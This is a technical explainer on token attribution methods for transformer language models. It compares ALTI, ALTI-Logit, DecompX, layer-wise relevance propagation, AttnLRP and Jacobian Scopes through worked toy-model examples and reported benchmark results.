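For models not trained on translation pairs, ALTI also gave the first of the five samples the largest contribution in over 95% of cases. Rollout's bias towards early tokens may explain some of this, but it can't be the only reason, because a task description placed before the samples received a very small contribution.

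Researchers still cite ALTI+ in work on hallucinations, but several recent detectors use other signals. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) finds hallucinations with an external model that compares the meanings of the source and the translation. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) trains a detector for Sinhala–English translation that takes both texts as input. The detector reached an AUC of 97% on artificial errors.

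Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, drew on the idea behind ALTI+ for a commercial translation service, but they had no access to the translation model's attention weights when evaluating its output. Instead, they used a separate program to match source words with translated words, then looked for runs of two or three unmatched translated words. In one example, a language model translated a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" into Dutch and added that the program was North Korea's. Even if they had full access to the model and could compute the average source share, such a small addition would probably have little effect on it.

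A model can also use the right source words and still write the wrong thing. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) measured how a model's cross-attention spreads over the source, another signal that doesn't involve any output word. This signal detected translations fully detached from the source with an AUC of about 95%, but it separated faithful from unfaithful news summaries with a balanced accuracy of only 57%, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained to check facts scored 70% and 74% on the two sets of summaries. Onyshchuk and colleagues explain that a model can attend to the correct part of an article but misstate its content. Similarly, if a model translated "Hunde bellen" as "Cats bark", the source share could be as high as for "Dogs bark".

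## Splitting one word's logit among the input tokens

ALTI is class-blind only because it stops at the final hidden state, *h*. A contribution method can go further and split a word's logit among the input tokens by taking the dot product of each token's part of *h* with that word's output vector. In the small model, "dogs" contributes (1, 2) to *h* and "often" contributes (6, 0), which add 2.5 and 3 to the logit for "bark".

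ALTI's results can't be used for this step, because ALTI reduces each part to a share, such as 1/3, which leaves no vector to multiply by an output vector. When Ferrando and colleagues made their method class-specific in 2023, they therefore used the output matrix earlier, at every layer.

### From layers to tokens

The residual stream at the last position starts as the last token's embedding, x⁰, and each block adds its output to it. If a_l and m_l are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer l, the final state is

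h = x⁰ + Σ_l a_l + Σ_l m_l

and the logit of word w is

logit(w) = u_w · x⁰ + Σ_l u_w · a_l + Σ_l u_w · m_l

Most models normalise the stream once more before the output matrix. The sum still holds if one keeps the scale of that normalisation fixed at its actual value, as *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) did for Chinchilla, a large language model from DeepMind. Each term is a direct logit contribution, which includes the effect a block's output has directly through the output matrix but not its effect through later blocks.

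The attention terms can be split further. As in ALTI, the output of an attention block is a sum of transformed vectors, one from each position. Writing T_lj for the vector from position j in layer l, that position adds u_w · T_lj to the logit. The simpler of the two methods that Ferrando and colleagues proposed, which they call Logit, credits this amount to the token at position j and adds up the layers:

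Logit score of token j for word w = Σ_l u_w · T_lj

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much two sources of text add to the next token's logit, summing the tokens' contributions over whole spans of the prompt.

The Logit method assumes that the vector at each position still represents the token that started there. In higher layers it also holds information from other tokens, so the second method, ALTI-Logit, uses ALTI's matrices to trace the vector back to the input. If m_js is the share of input token s in the vector that enters layer l at position j, then

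ALTI-Logit score of token s for word w = Σ_l Σ_j (u_w · T_lj) m_js

In the paper's illustration, the next word is "time". In one layer, the vectors at the second and third positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. The token "upon" makes up half of the second vector and a quarter of the third, so it gets 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6. The remaining 8 goes to the other tokens mixed into those two vectors.

The small model has only one layer, so there is no earlier mixing to trace and the two methods agree. For "bark", both give "dogs" 2.5 and "often" 3. For "bark" rather than "barks", both give "dogs" 4 and "often" 0.

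Only one of ALTI-Logit's two factors depends on the output word. That factor is how much each position adds to the word's logit in each layer. The other factor, the shares m_js, comes from ALTI and is the same for every word. If ALTI attributes one third of a vector to "dogs", ALTI-Logit assigns "dogs" one third of whatever that vector adds to the logit of "bark" or of "barks".

### Why gradient × input gives the same scores in the small model

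The scores of 2.5 and 3 are also the gradient × input scores, because the small model only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. In such a model, a token's gradient times its embedding equals the token's part of the logit.

In a real transformer, the attention weights also depend on the input. Suppose a weight and the value it multiplies both equal the input x, so the output is x². When x is 3, the output is 9, and a contribution method that holds the weight constant assigns all 9 to the input. Gradient × input assigns 18, because the derivative of x² at 3 is 6, which includes the input's effect on the weight as well as on the value.

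If a vector is a sum of parts, normalising it makes the gradient × input scores of those parts add up to about zero, however large the logit is. This happens because doubling the vector before normalisation hardly changes the result, so the gradient in the vector's own direction is almost zero. If the standard deviation is held constant when computing the gradient, the scores add up to the logit, apart from any learned bias.

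Another difference is that gradients pass through the feed-forward blocks, while ALTI-Logit does not trace those blocks' output back to any token.

### Tests on grammar and names

Ferrando and colleagues ran known-evidence tests on three sizes of GPT-2, a small OPT model and two BLOOM models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. All the maps explained the difference between the logits of an acceptable word and an unacceptable one. The test sentences included those from nine of the 11 BLiMP sets that Yin and Neubig had used. The two omitted sets contained many sentences like "Many people have", where either "many" or "people" could indicate that the verb is plural.

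They also used sentences such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", which should end with "Evelyn", so the evidence is the earlier mention of that name. The table shows the evidence's mean reciprocal rank for the smallest GPT-2 and the average distance in tokens between the evidence and the predicted word.

| Example | Distance | Logit | ALTI-Logit | Gradient norm | Random |
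|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "these children" | 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| "that unlucky person" | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| "Eva approached herself" | 3.2 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| "Even Danielle also leaves" | 3.2 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| "The grandfathers of Diana drink" | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| "Lee gave a grape to Evelyn" | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

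Both methods did much better than the gradient norm on most sets, and they always ranked the right name first in the sentences about Lee and Evelyn. But they did worse than random scores on the sentences with "even", where the gradient norm did best.

Ferrando and colleagues concluded that ALTI-Logit works better when the evidence is far from the prediction, because tracing the mixing matters more in long contexts. Its lead over Logit on subject–verb agreement fits this. In longer sentences, with the subject about 16 tokens before the verb, ALTI-Logit scored 0.57 and Logit 0.45, although some of the evidence labels for those sentences were wrong. But distance can't be the only factor, because each method scores higher on one of the two sets with a distance of 3.2, and they tie at 14.9. The type of grammar may matter as much. Arras and colleagues later found that ALTI-Logit's ranking among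 methods also depends on the model family.

The scores also helped explain failures. When the largest GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical word a higher logit, the evidence tokens tended to add less to the logit difference than when it gave the grammatical word a higher logit.

Translation shows more directly what the output matrix adds. Ferrando and colleagues compared two ways of scoring source positions against human word alignments. Scoring by closeness to the attention block's output had an error rate of 38.8% for the German–English model and 36.4% for M2M. Scoring by how much each position added to the reference word's logit reduced the error rates to 26.0% and 27.3%. The logit method also works when the model would have written a different word from the reference. These rates are for the best layer in each case, so a user who doesn't know which layer to choose may get more errors.

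### What the feed-forward blocks add

ALTI-Logit divides only the attention terms among the tokens. It reports the feed-forward terms as one number per layer, and Arras and colleagues note that the token scores add up to the logit only with these numbers included.

A feed-forward block consists of many units, each of which adds a fixed vector scaled by how strongly the input activates it. In their own analysis of GPT-2, Ferrando and colleagues found one unit that raised the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", and another that did the reverse after "these" or "those". Such a unit turns information from the determiner into a preference for one form of the noun. ALTI-Logit includes that preference in the logit but does not attribute any of it to the determiner.

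The unassigned part can be decisive in larger models too. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematical solutions in which a model wrote a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. In five late feed-forward layers of Llama-3.3-70B, they removed the component of the output that separates plus from minus. On average, this reduced the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 logits in determinant problems, while removing any single attention head they tested reduced it by at most 0.03. For such an error, a map based only on the attention terms could leave out most of what decided the sign.

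### DecompX: carrying whole vectors to the output

DecompX keeps a separate vector for each token through all the layers and assigns the feed-forward output to tokens as well. Modarressi and colleagues designed it so that the vectors always add up to the model's hidden state.

The attention blocks and the normalisation are straightforward once the attention weights and standard deviations are held constant. The activation function in the feed-forward block isn't, because applying it to each token's part separately would give results that don't add up to the right total. DecompX therefore replaces it with a straight line through the origin and the actual point. If the input to a unit is z and the activation function is f, every part is multiplied by the same slope:

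slope = f(z) / z

GELU, a common activation function, turns 1 into 0.84. If the input of 1 is the sum of 3 from "dogs" and −2 from "often", multiplying each part by the slope (output divided by input, here 0.84) gives 2.52 and −1.68, which add up to the output of 0.84.

A block adds the same constants, called biases, whatever the input is, so they don't come from any particular token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of the bias's dot product with each token's vector. In the small model, a bias of (1, 0) would have a dot product of 1 with the vector for "dogs", (1, 2), and 6 with (6, 0), so "dogs" would get 1/7 of the bias. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule after preliminary tests and say that others are possible.

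Finally, DecompX passes the token vectors through the classification head, the small network that turns BERT's final state into one score per label. This gives each label its own map of signed token scores, which add up to the label's logit. In one example, BERT predicted that one sentence followed from another. ALTI and GlobEnc highlighted the words "or bolted", which had little to do with that label but mattered for "contradiction", whereas DecompX's maps distinguished the two labels.

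### How much the classification head matters

Modarressi and colleagues ran deletion tests with BERT on four tasks, masking tokens instead of removing them. They then repeated the tests with parts of DecompX left out. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Film reviews | Sentence inference | Question answering | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
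| Without feed-forward blocks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |

Leaving out the classification head lowered DecompX's score the most on every task, and by more than half on film reviews. Without the head, DecompX still accounted for the layers in detail, but it scored below ALTI, a simpler class-blind method, on film reviews and hate speech.

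Part of the gain comes from the sign, which shows whether a token supports or opposes the label. Without the head there is no label, so the researchers ranked tokens by the length of their vectors, which lets opposing tokens rank near the top. They scored the gradient methods by length too, which put those methods at a disadvantage, as it had in the 2022 tests of ALTI.

DecompX was also good at identifying tokens the classifier didn't need. Keeping only the 10% of tokens it ranked highest in film reviews reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for the next best contribution method and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

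Modarressi and colleagues didn't have the resources to test GPT-2 or other large language models, so the ablation shows only that the output layer improves maps of classifiers with a few labels.

### The same logit, split another way

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) presents a very similar method for models that write from left to right. It divides the logits of the whole vocabulary at once, giving each input token one number per word. It approximates the activation function by its tangent at the actual input value instead of by a line through the origin. The tangent's intercept goes into a separate bias term that isn't assigned to any token.

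For the GELU unit above, the tangent at 1 has a slope of 1.08. The parts of 3 and −2 become 3.25 and −2.17, and the remaining −0.24 goes to the bias term, so the total is still 0.84. Both splits add up exactly, but one gives "dogs" 2.52 and the other gives it 3.25, so a correct total doesn't prove that each token has received the right amount.

Oh and Schuler measure a token's importance by subtracting its list from the logits, reapplying the softmax and taking the drop in the next word's log-probability. For "bark" in the small model, "dogs" scores 0.98 and "often" 0.07, using base-2 logarithms. On a small OPT model, the scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms. The most important tokens were mainly words that often occur with the predicted word, and secondarily words grammatically linked to it. *Why bother with geometry?* (2023) uses the same approximation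 in translation models to split hidden states into parts from the source sentence, the target prefix and the biases. ALTI+ estimates the same division with shares.

### When later layers undo a contribution

A direct contribution can be large even if a later layer removes it. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six of the eight attention heads in the third layer of a four-layer transformer together erased about 91% of what one head in the first layer had written to the residual stream.

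Janiak and colleagues then gave the model the text "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which it continued with "bottom". The first-layer head's direct contribution favoured "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, the contribution stayed the same, so it couldn't have reflected the prompt's content. The same replacement strongly affected the other heads with large contributions. The researchers had picked the prompts to expose the problem, and studied one head in one small model.

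A method that assigns logits to tokens can still be correct when a later layer erases a token's contribution, if it attributes that layer's output to the right token. Suppose the small model had a second layer that read only the second entry of (7, 2) and added (−1, −2), removing exactly what "dogs" had contributed. The final state would be (6, 0), and "bark" and "barks" would both have a logit of 3.

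| Token | Logit of "bark" after first layer | DecompX, after second layer | ALTI-Logit, after second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 2.5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| "often" | 3 | 3 | 1.33 |

DecompX keeps the vectors separate and finds nothing left from "dogs". ALTI-Logit divides the second layer's −2.5 by ALTI's shares of 1/3 and 2/3, so most of the subtraction goes to "often" and "dogs" ranks first.

### Do the parts predict what happens when one removes them?

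Holding the attention weights and normalisation constant makes the contributions add up to the logit, but removing a component from the model changes both. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) state in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that the summed contributions of a set of attention heads predict the effect of removing them only up to an error term, which covers the final normalisation and any resulting changes in what later layers compute. This error need not be small, even though the residual stream is a sum.

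The gap between a component's direct contribution and its total effect can be large. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* compared the two in Chinchilla for the 45 components that contributed most. They agreed "only somewhat", and the top two components had much smaller total effects than their direct contributions suggested.

Agarwal and colleagues report that direct contributions mislead "in both directions". In Phi-4, one head added 2.89 logits to the wrong sign's lead in determinant problems and 3.99 in integration problems, more than any feed-forward layer did. Removing that head reduced the lead by only 0.46 and 0.23, and both effects vanished when they reran the test. In Gemma, some late heads had direct contributions of almost zero, yet removing all those that promoted the wrong sign reduced its lead by 0.8 logits in new integration problems. These heads acted through later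 feed-forward layers.

The Phi-4 result doesn't prove that the head contributed nothing. About 15 layers in that model write the same sign, often with a large margin, so the others may be enough without the head. A removal test measures whether a component is needed, not how much it added. It is still the relevant test for someone who wants to change the model's answer.

Contributions also largely cancel each other. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split logits among feed-forward units and attention channels in 18 models. Contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times the net total, so those in its favour were eight times the net total. If a method credited 10% of the supporting contributions to the wrong input token, the error would be about 80% of the net total. Maps that split a logit by input token therefore depend heavily on the rules for tracing each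 contribution, such as ALTI's shares or the line through the origin.

Even so, signed contributions can identify components that matter. In Oskin's main model, eight components identified this way were typically enough to produce the same token when all the others at that position were set to zero. Eight randomly chosen components never produced it in 115 predictions.

The tokens a contribution comes from also matter. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tested how well models find a fact in a long text. Removing the heads that raised the answer's logit by drawing on the passage with the fact sharply reduced performance. Removing heads with equally large contributions from elsewhere in the text did no more harm than removing random ones. Finding this difference required splitting the logit by position as well as by head.

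Li and colleagues used direct contributions to choose which attention heads in Pythia-410M to test further. They changed how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how the model's preference between two answer words shifted. They ranked all 384 heads by direct contribution, kept half, and chose among those by removing heads or replacing their outputs. When measured by removal, the final sets of 1 to 12 heads accounted for 66% to 92% of the shift. Janiak and colleagues likewise recommend checking direct contributions by replacing activations, and trying prompts with different correct answers.

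## Methods that combine gradients with contributions

ALTI-Logit and DecompX make contributions class-specific by multiplying them by a word's output vector. A gradient is also class-specific, because the derivative of a word's logit with respect to anything inside the model already includes that vector. Several methods use gradients for this reason, and some produce contributions rather than sensitivities.

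### Gradient-weighted rollout

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, so its map is the same for every class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made it class-specific by bringing in the gradient of a chosen class. A simpler version followed in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021). It multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the class's score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the attention heads. For a language model, the class's score is a word's logit:

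Ā = mean over heads of max(0, A ⊙ ∂logit(w)/∂A)

Like rollout, it then adds the identity matrix for the residual connection and multiplies the layers' matrices:

R = (I + Ā_L) · … · (I + Ā_1)

In the small model, a higher weight on "dogs" would add more of the vector (4, 8) to *h*, so the derivative of the "bark" logit with respect to that weight is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 8 = 10. The derivative for the weight on "often" is 4. Multiplying these derivatives by the weights, 0.25 and 0.75, gives 2.5 and 3, which equal the two tokens' contributions to the logit. For "barks" the products are −1.5 and 3, and the negative one is set to 0. For "blue" both products are negative, so only the identity matrix remains.

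The method can therefore distinguish "bark" from "barks", which plain rollout can't. But it discards evidence against a word, because it sets negative products to zero before averaging across heads. If a token's product is 3 in one head and −3 in another, the average is 1.5 instead of 0.

The scores also lack conservation, meaning that they don't add up to the logit. Each product is already in units of the logit, and the formula multiplies these products across layers. Suppose one route through the model uses attention in a single layer and scores 2, while another uses attention in two layers and scores 2 × 2 = 4. If every output vector became twice as long, all the logits and gradients would double. The first route's score would rise to 4 and the second's to 16, even though each token's share of the logit would stay the same. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes the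 scores of the 2020 version as approximating a mean of squared contributions, which differs from importance as defined in additive methods.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues devised for image classifiers in 2015, starts with the logit of one possible output word and uses it as the word's relevance. It then works back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among that unit's inputs. This division is meant to keep the sum of the relevances in every layer equal to the logit. A token's score is the sum of the relevances of its embedding's entries.

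A linear layer computes z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the output:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

Suppose a unit has inputs of 3 and 2, weights of 2 and −1, and no bias. Its output is 6 − 2 = 4. If its relevance is 2, the first input gets 6/4 × 2 = 3 and the second gets −2/4 × 2 = −1, which add up to 2.

In the small model, the logit of "bark" is 5.5, of which the first entry of *h* supplies 3.5 and the second supplies 2. One seventh of the first entry came from "dogs" and six sevenths from "often", and all of the second came from "dogs". "Dogs" therefore gets 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and "often" gets 3. Starting from the logit of "barks" instead gives "dogs" −1.5 and "often" 3. LRP gives the same scores as ALTI-Logit, although it works in the opposite direction.

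The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative parts nearly cancel. If a unit's parts are 100 and −99, a relevance of 1 turns into relevances of 100 and −99. Chefer and colleagues found that relevances grew this way at residual connections, and rescaled them to limit the growth. Many versions of LRP also add a small number, ε, to the denominator so that it can't be zero, which means a little of the relevance isn't passed on.

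### Activations, normalisation and attention

An activation function has one input and one output per unit, so LRP passes all of the output's relevance to that input. Together with the linear rule, this has the same effect as DecompX's line through the origin.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, examined where plain gradient × input fails to conserve the total, and identified normalisation and attention as the main causes. For normalisation they proved that

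sum of scores before = (1 − Var / (Var + ε)) × sum of scores after

where Var is the variance of the values and ε is a small constant in the normalisation formula. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about a millionth of the total survives. Like DecompX, Ali and colleagues avoid this by treating the standard deviation as a constant.

In attention, gradient × input also counts a token's effect on the attention weights, so the total of its scores can be too large or too small. Some methods therefore treat these weights as constants, which turns attention into a weighted sum of token vectors. The rule for linear layers then applies and assigns all the relevance to those vectors.

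The researchers checked the totals on two models, one that classifies film reviews and one that recognises handwritten digits. LRP's totals closely followed the models' output scores, with small deviations that the researchers thought were probably due to biases. For the digits, the totals from gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the output.

This form of LRP treats the same quantities as constant as DecompX, but works backward from the output vector instead of forward from the embeddings. Apart from biases, the two should give the same token scores, because multiplying a sequence of matrices gives the same product whether one starts from the left or the right.

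### What AttnLRP changes

If a method treats the attention weights as constants, its map leaves out each token's influence on those weights. The model computes them from dot products between a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at each sending position. A softmax turns the dot products into weights, which multiply the value vectors. AttnLRP passes relevance back through all of these steps, so the queries and keys receive relevance too.

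The first difficulty is that both factors of a product now vary. Applying the linear rule to each factor in turn would give each the product's full relevance and double the total. AttnLRP therefore gives each factor half. Achtibat and colleagues show that the Shapley value gives the same split if an absent factor is treated as zero, because setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero.

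For the softmax, AttnLRP uses

R_i = s_i · (R'_i − a_i Σ_j R'_j)

where s_i is the dot product for position i, a_i is the resulting attention weight and R'_i is that weight's relevance. This step doesn't conserve the total. Achtibat and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because a softmax gives every position an equal weight even when all its inputs are zero. Part of its output therefore doesn't come from the inputs, and they let that part absorb relevance as a bias would.

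Earlier versions of LRP forced the softmax to conserve relevance. This can assign relevance to an input that is zero, and the next backward step then divides by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on Llama-2, which had to complete an answer about how high a 1922 expedition climbed on Mount Everest. The relevances reached about ±10¹⁵, and the maps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4, and the token with the correct answer had the highest score. Treating the attention weights as constants also kept the numbers small, but put a lot of relevance on the token that marks the start of the text.

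### The same scores from a modified gradient

Arras and colleagues prove that one can compute both LRP and AttnLRP as gradient × input on a slightly modified model, even though LRP looks very different from a gradient method. The modified model gives exactly the same outputs, but its gradients differ because it treats some quantities as constants in the backward pass. Deep learning libraries let a programmer mark quantities this way. Square brackets mark them below.

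The proof goes layer by layer. Let g_j be the derivative of the logit with respect to z_j, and suppose that the relevance of z_j is g_j z_j. This is true at the output, where the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1 and the relevance is the logit. For a linear layer, the chain rule gives g_i = Σ_j w_ij g_j. Multiplying by x_i gives

x_i g_i = Σ_j x_i w_ij g_j = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

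which is the LRP rule for linear layers, without ε. These layers therefore need no modification, and the program never has to divide by z_j. The other parts need the following changes:

| Part of the model | Modified calculation | Effect on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function f | x · [f(x) / x] | All of it goes to x |
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / [standard deviation] | The linear rule applies |
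| Attention weight a times value v, in LRP | [a] · v | All of it goes to v |
| Product of a and b, in AttnLRP | 0.5ab + [0.5ab] | Half goes to each factor |
| Softmax, in AttnLRP | No change | Ordinary gradient × input |

The product layer shows how this works. Its two halves add up to ab, so the output is unchanged, but the second half has no gradient. If g is the derivative of the logit with respect to the product, then the derivative with respect to a is 0.5b · g, and

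R_a = a · 0.5b · g = 0.5 · (ab · g) = 0.5 · R_ab

In the earlier example, where a weight and a value both equal 3, gradient × input assigns 18 to the input, twice the output. LRP assigns 9, all through the value. AttnLRP also assigns 9, with 4.5 through the weight and 4.5 through the value.

In 2022, Ali and colleagues had already proposed blocking gradients in attention and normalisation, but their implementation didn't apply LRP's rule to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. Arras and colleagues, who added AttnLRP and a full set of proofs, credit Eberle and colleagues with the first version for a complete transformer, in 2023. The page *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* in the documentation of LXT, AttnLRP's software library, now explains the method in this form. Tan and colleagues also used this form to make their maps of model failures.

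Related methods apply the same idea to components inside the model. A common technique estimates each component's effect from a gradient, and *RelP* (2025) replaces that gradient with LRP's coefficient. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLRP, RelP and another method, GIM, as gradient × input with manual changes to the backward pass.

### What makes a score a contribution

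LRP's scores are contributions rather than sensitivities, even though a program computes them by differentiation. Treating the attention weights, standard deviations and activation slopes as constants makes the model linear apart from its biases, like the small model, where gradient × input gave each token's part of the logit.

They are contributions only if we assume that these quantities are constants. For example, suppose the small model computed its attention weights from the input, with dot products of 0 for "dogs" and 1.10 for "often". The softmax would turn these into the same weights as before, 0.25 and 0.75. The logit of "bark" would still be 5.5, but the methods would now attribute it differently.

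| Method | Treatment of attention | "dogs" | "often" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Weights are constants | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| AttnLRP | Products split in half, gradient through the softmax | 1.25 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| Gradient × input | Nothing is constant | 2.5 | 0.53 | 3.03 |

"Often" loses relevance in the last two rows because attending more to it would mean attending less to "dogs", which would lower the logit. AttnLRP and gradient × input include this effect, so they rank "dogs" first, while LRP ranks "often" first. In AttnLRP, the softmax absorbs the missing 3.37. All three methods work backward from the same logit, and the arithmetic in every row is correct.

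The choice of constants also determines what kind of change the scores describe. LRP's scores correctly predict how the logit would change if one removed a token's embedding but kept every attention weight, standard deviation and slope fixed. As with direct logit contributions, a real deletion can have a different effect.

Researchers disagree on whether to treat attention weights as constants. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), a recent method called DAVE treats them as constants, like the method of Ali and colleagues. In tests that replaced tokens in order of importance, Achtibat and colleagues got better results when they included the softmax. But in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the scores with the effect of removing one token at a time from BERT's input, and found that constant weights did better. The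 advantage came mainly from the middle and later layers, several of which spread attention fairly evenly. You, Zeng and colleagues suggest that a gradient at a flat softmax can miss the large effect of removing an input altogether.

### Additivity, rules and biases

Unlike ordinary gradient × input scores, LRP scores add up to the logit, except for what biases and stabilisers absorb, but more than one rule meets this condition. In the example with parts of 6 and −2, a relevance of 2 was divided into 3 and −1. A rule that counts only positive parts, like the one Voita and colleagues used for translation models, would give 2 and 0. Both results add up to 2, but only the first shows that the second input opposed the output. The plain rule produced noisy maps for vision transformers, so Achtibat and colleagues use a compromise for those models that gives extra weight to parts with the same sign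 as the output. They saw no such noise in language models.

Chefer and colleagues note that some propagation methods for image networks give much the same map whichever class they start from. Two variants of LRP address this by contrasting the map for one class with the maps for all the others, much like contrastive explanations of language models.

AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. give the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program first multiplies 2 by 3, AttnLRP's equal split gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the other numbers. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. In both cases, the function and its ordinary gradients are the same, and setting any one number to zero removes the full 24.

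You et al. confirmed the problem in small image classifiers whose attention has no softmax. These models can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first, and the two orders gave different maps. In ordinary attention, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping, but You et al. suspect that similar problems remain.

The methods also disagree about how to treat biases. If the unit with parts of 6 and −2 also had a bias of 4, its output would be 8. From a relevance of 2, the inputs would get 1.5 and −0.5, and the bias would get the remaining 1. Arras and colleagues point out that LRP's token scores add up to exactly the logit only if all the model's biases are set to zero, which is a useful way to check the code. Another option is to share the bias's relevance among the inputs. DecompX does a version of this, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that sharing it equally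 can cause the same explosions as in the softmax.

Relevance can also go to information about a token's position. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignore the positional encodings, which represent each token's position, and that this breaks conservation and loses the relevance that comes from structure and position. A map that assigns all relevance to words can't show this part separately, even when word order decides the prediction.

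## Explaining the whole output distribution

Gradient methods usually start from one word's score, but they can start from any number that depends on the model's output. If that number describes the whole probability distribution, the user doesn't have to choose a word. The resulting map is class-blind, like the mixing maps of rollout and ALTI, but unlike them it can take the output matrix into account.

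### One formula, three directions

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced three scores of this form, the Jacobian Scopes, and they have revised the work several times since. All three use the Jacobian J_i, the matrix of derivatives of *h* with respect to the embedding of token i. The user picks a direction d in the space of hidden states and computes

influence of token i = ‖dᵀ J_i‖

Each token's score measures how far small changes to its embedding can move *h* along d. One backward pass from the dot product d · h gives the scores of all the tokens. The choice of d determines what the scores explain.

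| Method | Direction d | Explained quantity | d in the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | Output vector of a chosen word | That word's logit | (0.5, 1) for "bark" |
| Fisher Scope | Direction in which moving *h* changes the distribution most | Whole distribution | About (0, 1) |
| Temperature Scope | Direction of *h* itself | Confidence | (0.96, 0.27) |

Semantic Scope is the gradient norm of a word's logit under a new name. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope don't need a word.

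### Why the ordinary gradient is zero

Explaining the distribution requires a number for how much it has changed. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original distribution p and the changed one q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With the input unchanged, they are the same, so the divergence is at its minimum and its slope is zero in every direction. An ordinary gradient map would therefore give every token a score of zero.

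The directions differ in how sharply the KL divergence curves upwards from that minimum. For a small change δ in *h*,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. For a softmax output,

F = Σ_v p(v) (u_v − ū)(u_v − ū)ᵀ, with ū = Σ_v p(v) u_v

F is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with each word weighted by its probability. If the likely words' output vectors differ along some direction, moving *h* in that direction raises some of their logits more than others and changes the distribution. Where the vectors have the same component, their logits all change by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. Fisher Scope uses the direction with the most variance, which is the first eigenvector of F.

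The same curvature, measured with respect to the embedding of token i, is J_iᵀ F J_i. Second-order calculations normally need the second derivatives of the whole network, which take a lot of computation. Here those derivatives are only ever multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero, so they drop out. Liu and colleagues point out that J_iᵀ F J_i is therefore exact, even though it uses only first derivatives.

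### Sensitive to "often", decided by "dogs"

In the small model, the weighted variance of the output vectors' second entry is about 0.071, while the first entry's is only about 0.0001. The second entry separates "bark" from "barks". The first separates the two verbs from "blue", which is too improbable to add much to the variance. The Fisher direction is therefore almost exactly (0, 1).

The Jacobian of each token is its attention weight times the identity matrix, so the influence scores are 0.25 for "dogs" and 0.75 for "often". "Often" ranks first, even though the second entry of its embedding is zero and it carries no information about grammatical number.

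As a measure of sensitivity, this is correct. Adding 0.1 to the second entry of the embedding of "often" gives a KL divergence of about 0.0002, nine times as much as the same change to "dogs". But other calculations about the same distribution rank "dogs" first:

| Calculation | "dogs" | "often" |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher Scope | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| KL divergence after setting the embedding to zero | 0.60 | 0.05 |
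| Contribution to *h* along the Fisher direction | 2.0 | 0.01 |

None of these calculations involves choosing a word. "Often" comes first in the top row because Fisher Scope measures sensitivity, not because it explains the whole distribution. The bottom row is gradient × input with the Fisher direction in place of an output vector. Its signs would have no meaning on their own, because the Fisher direction is an eigenvector and the opposite direction is equally valid.

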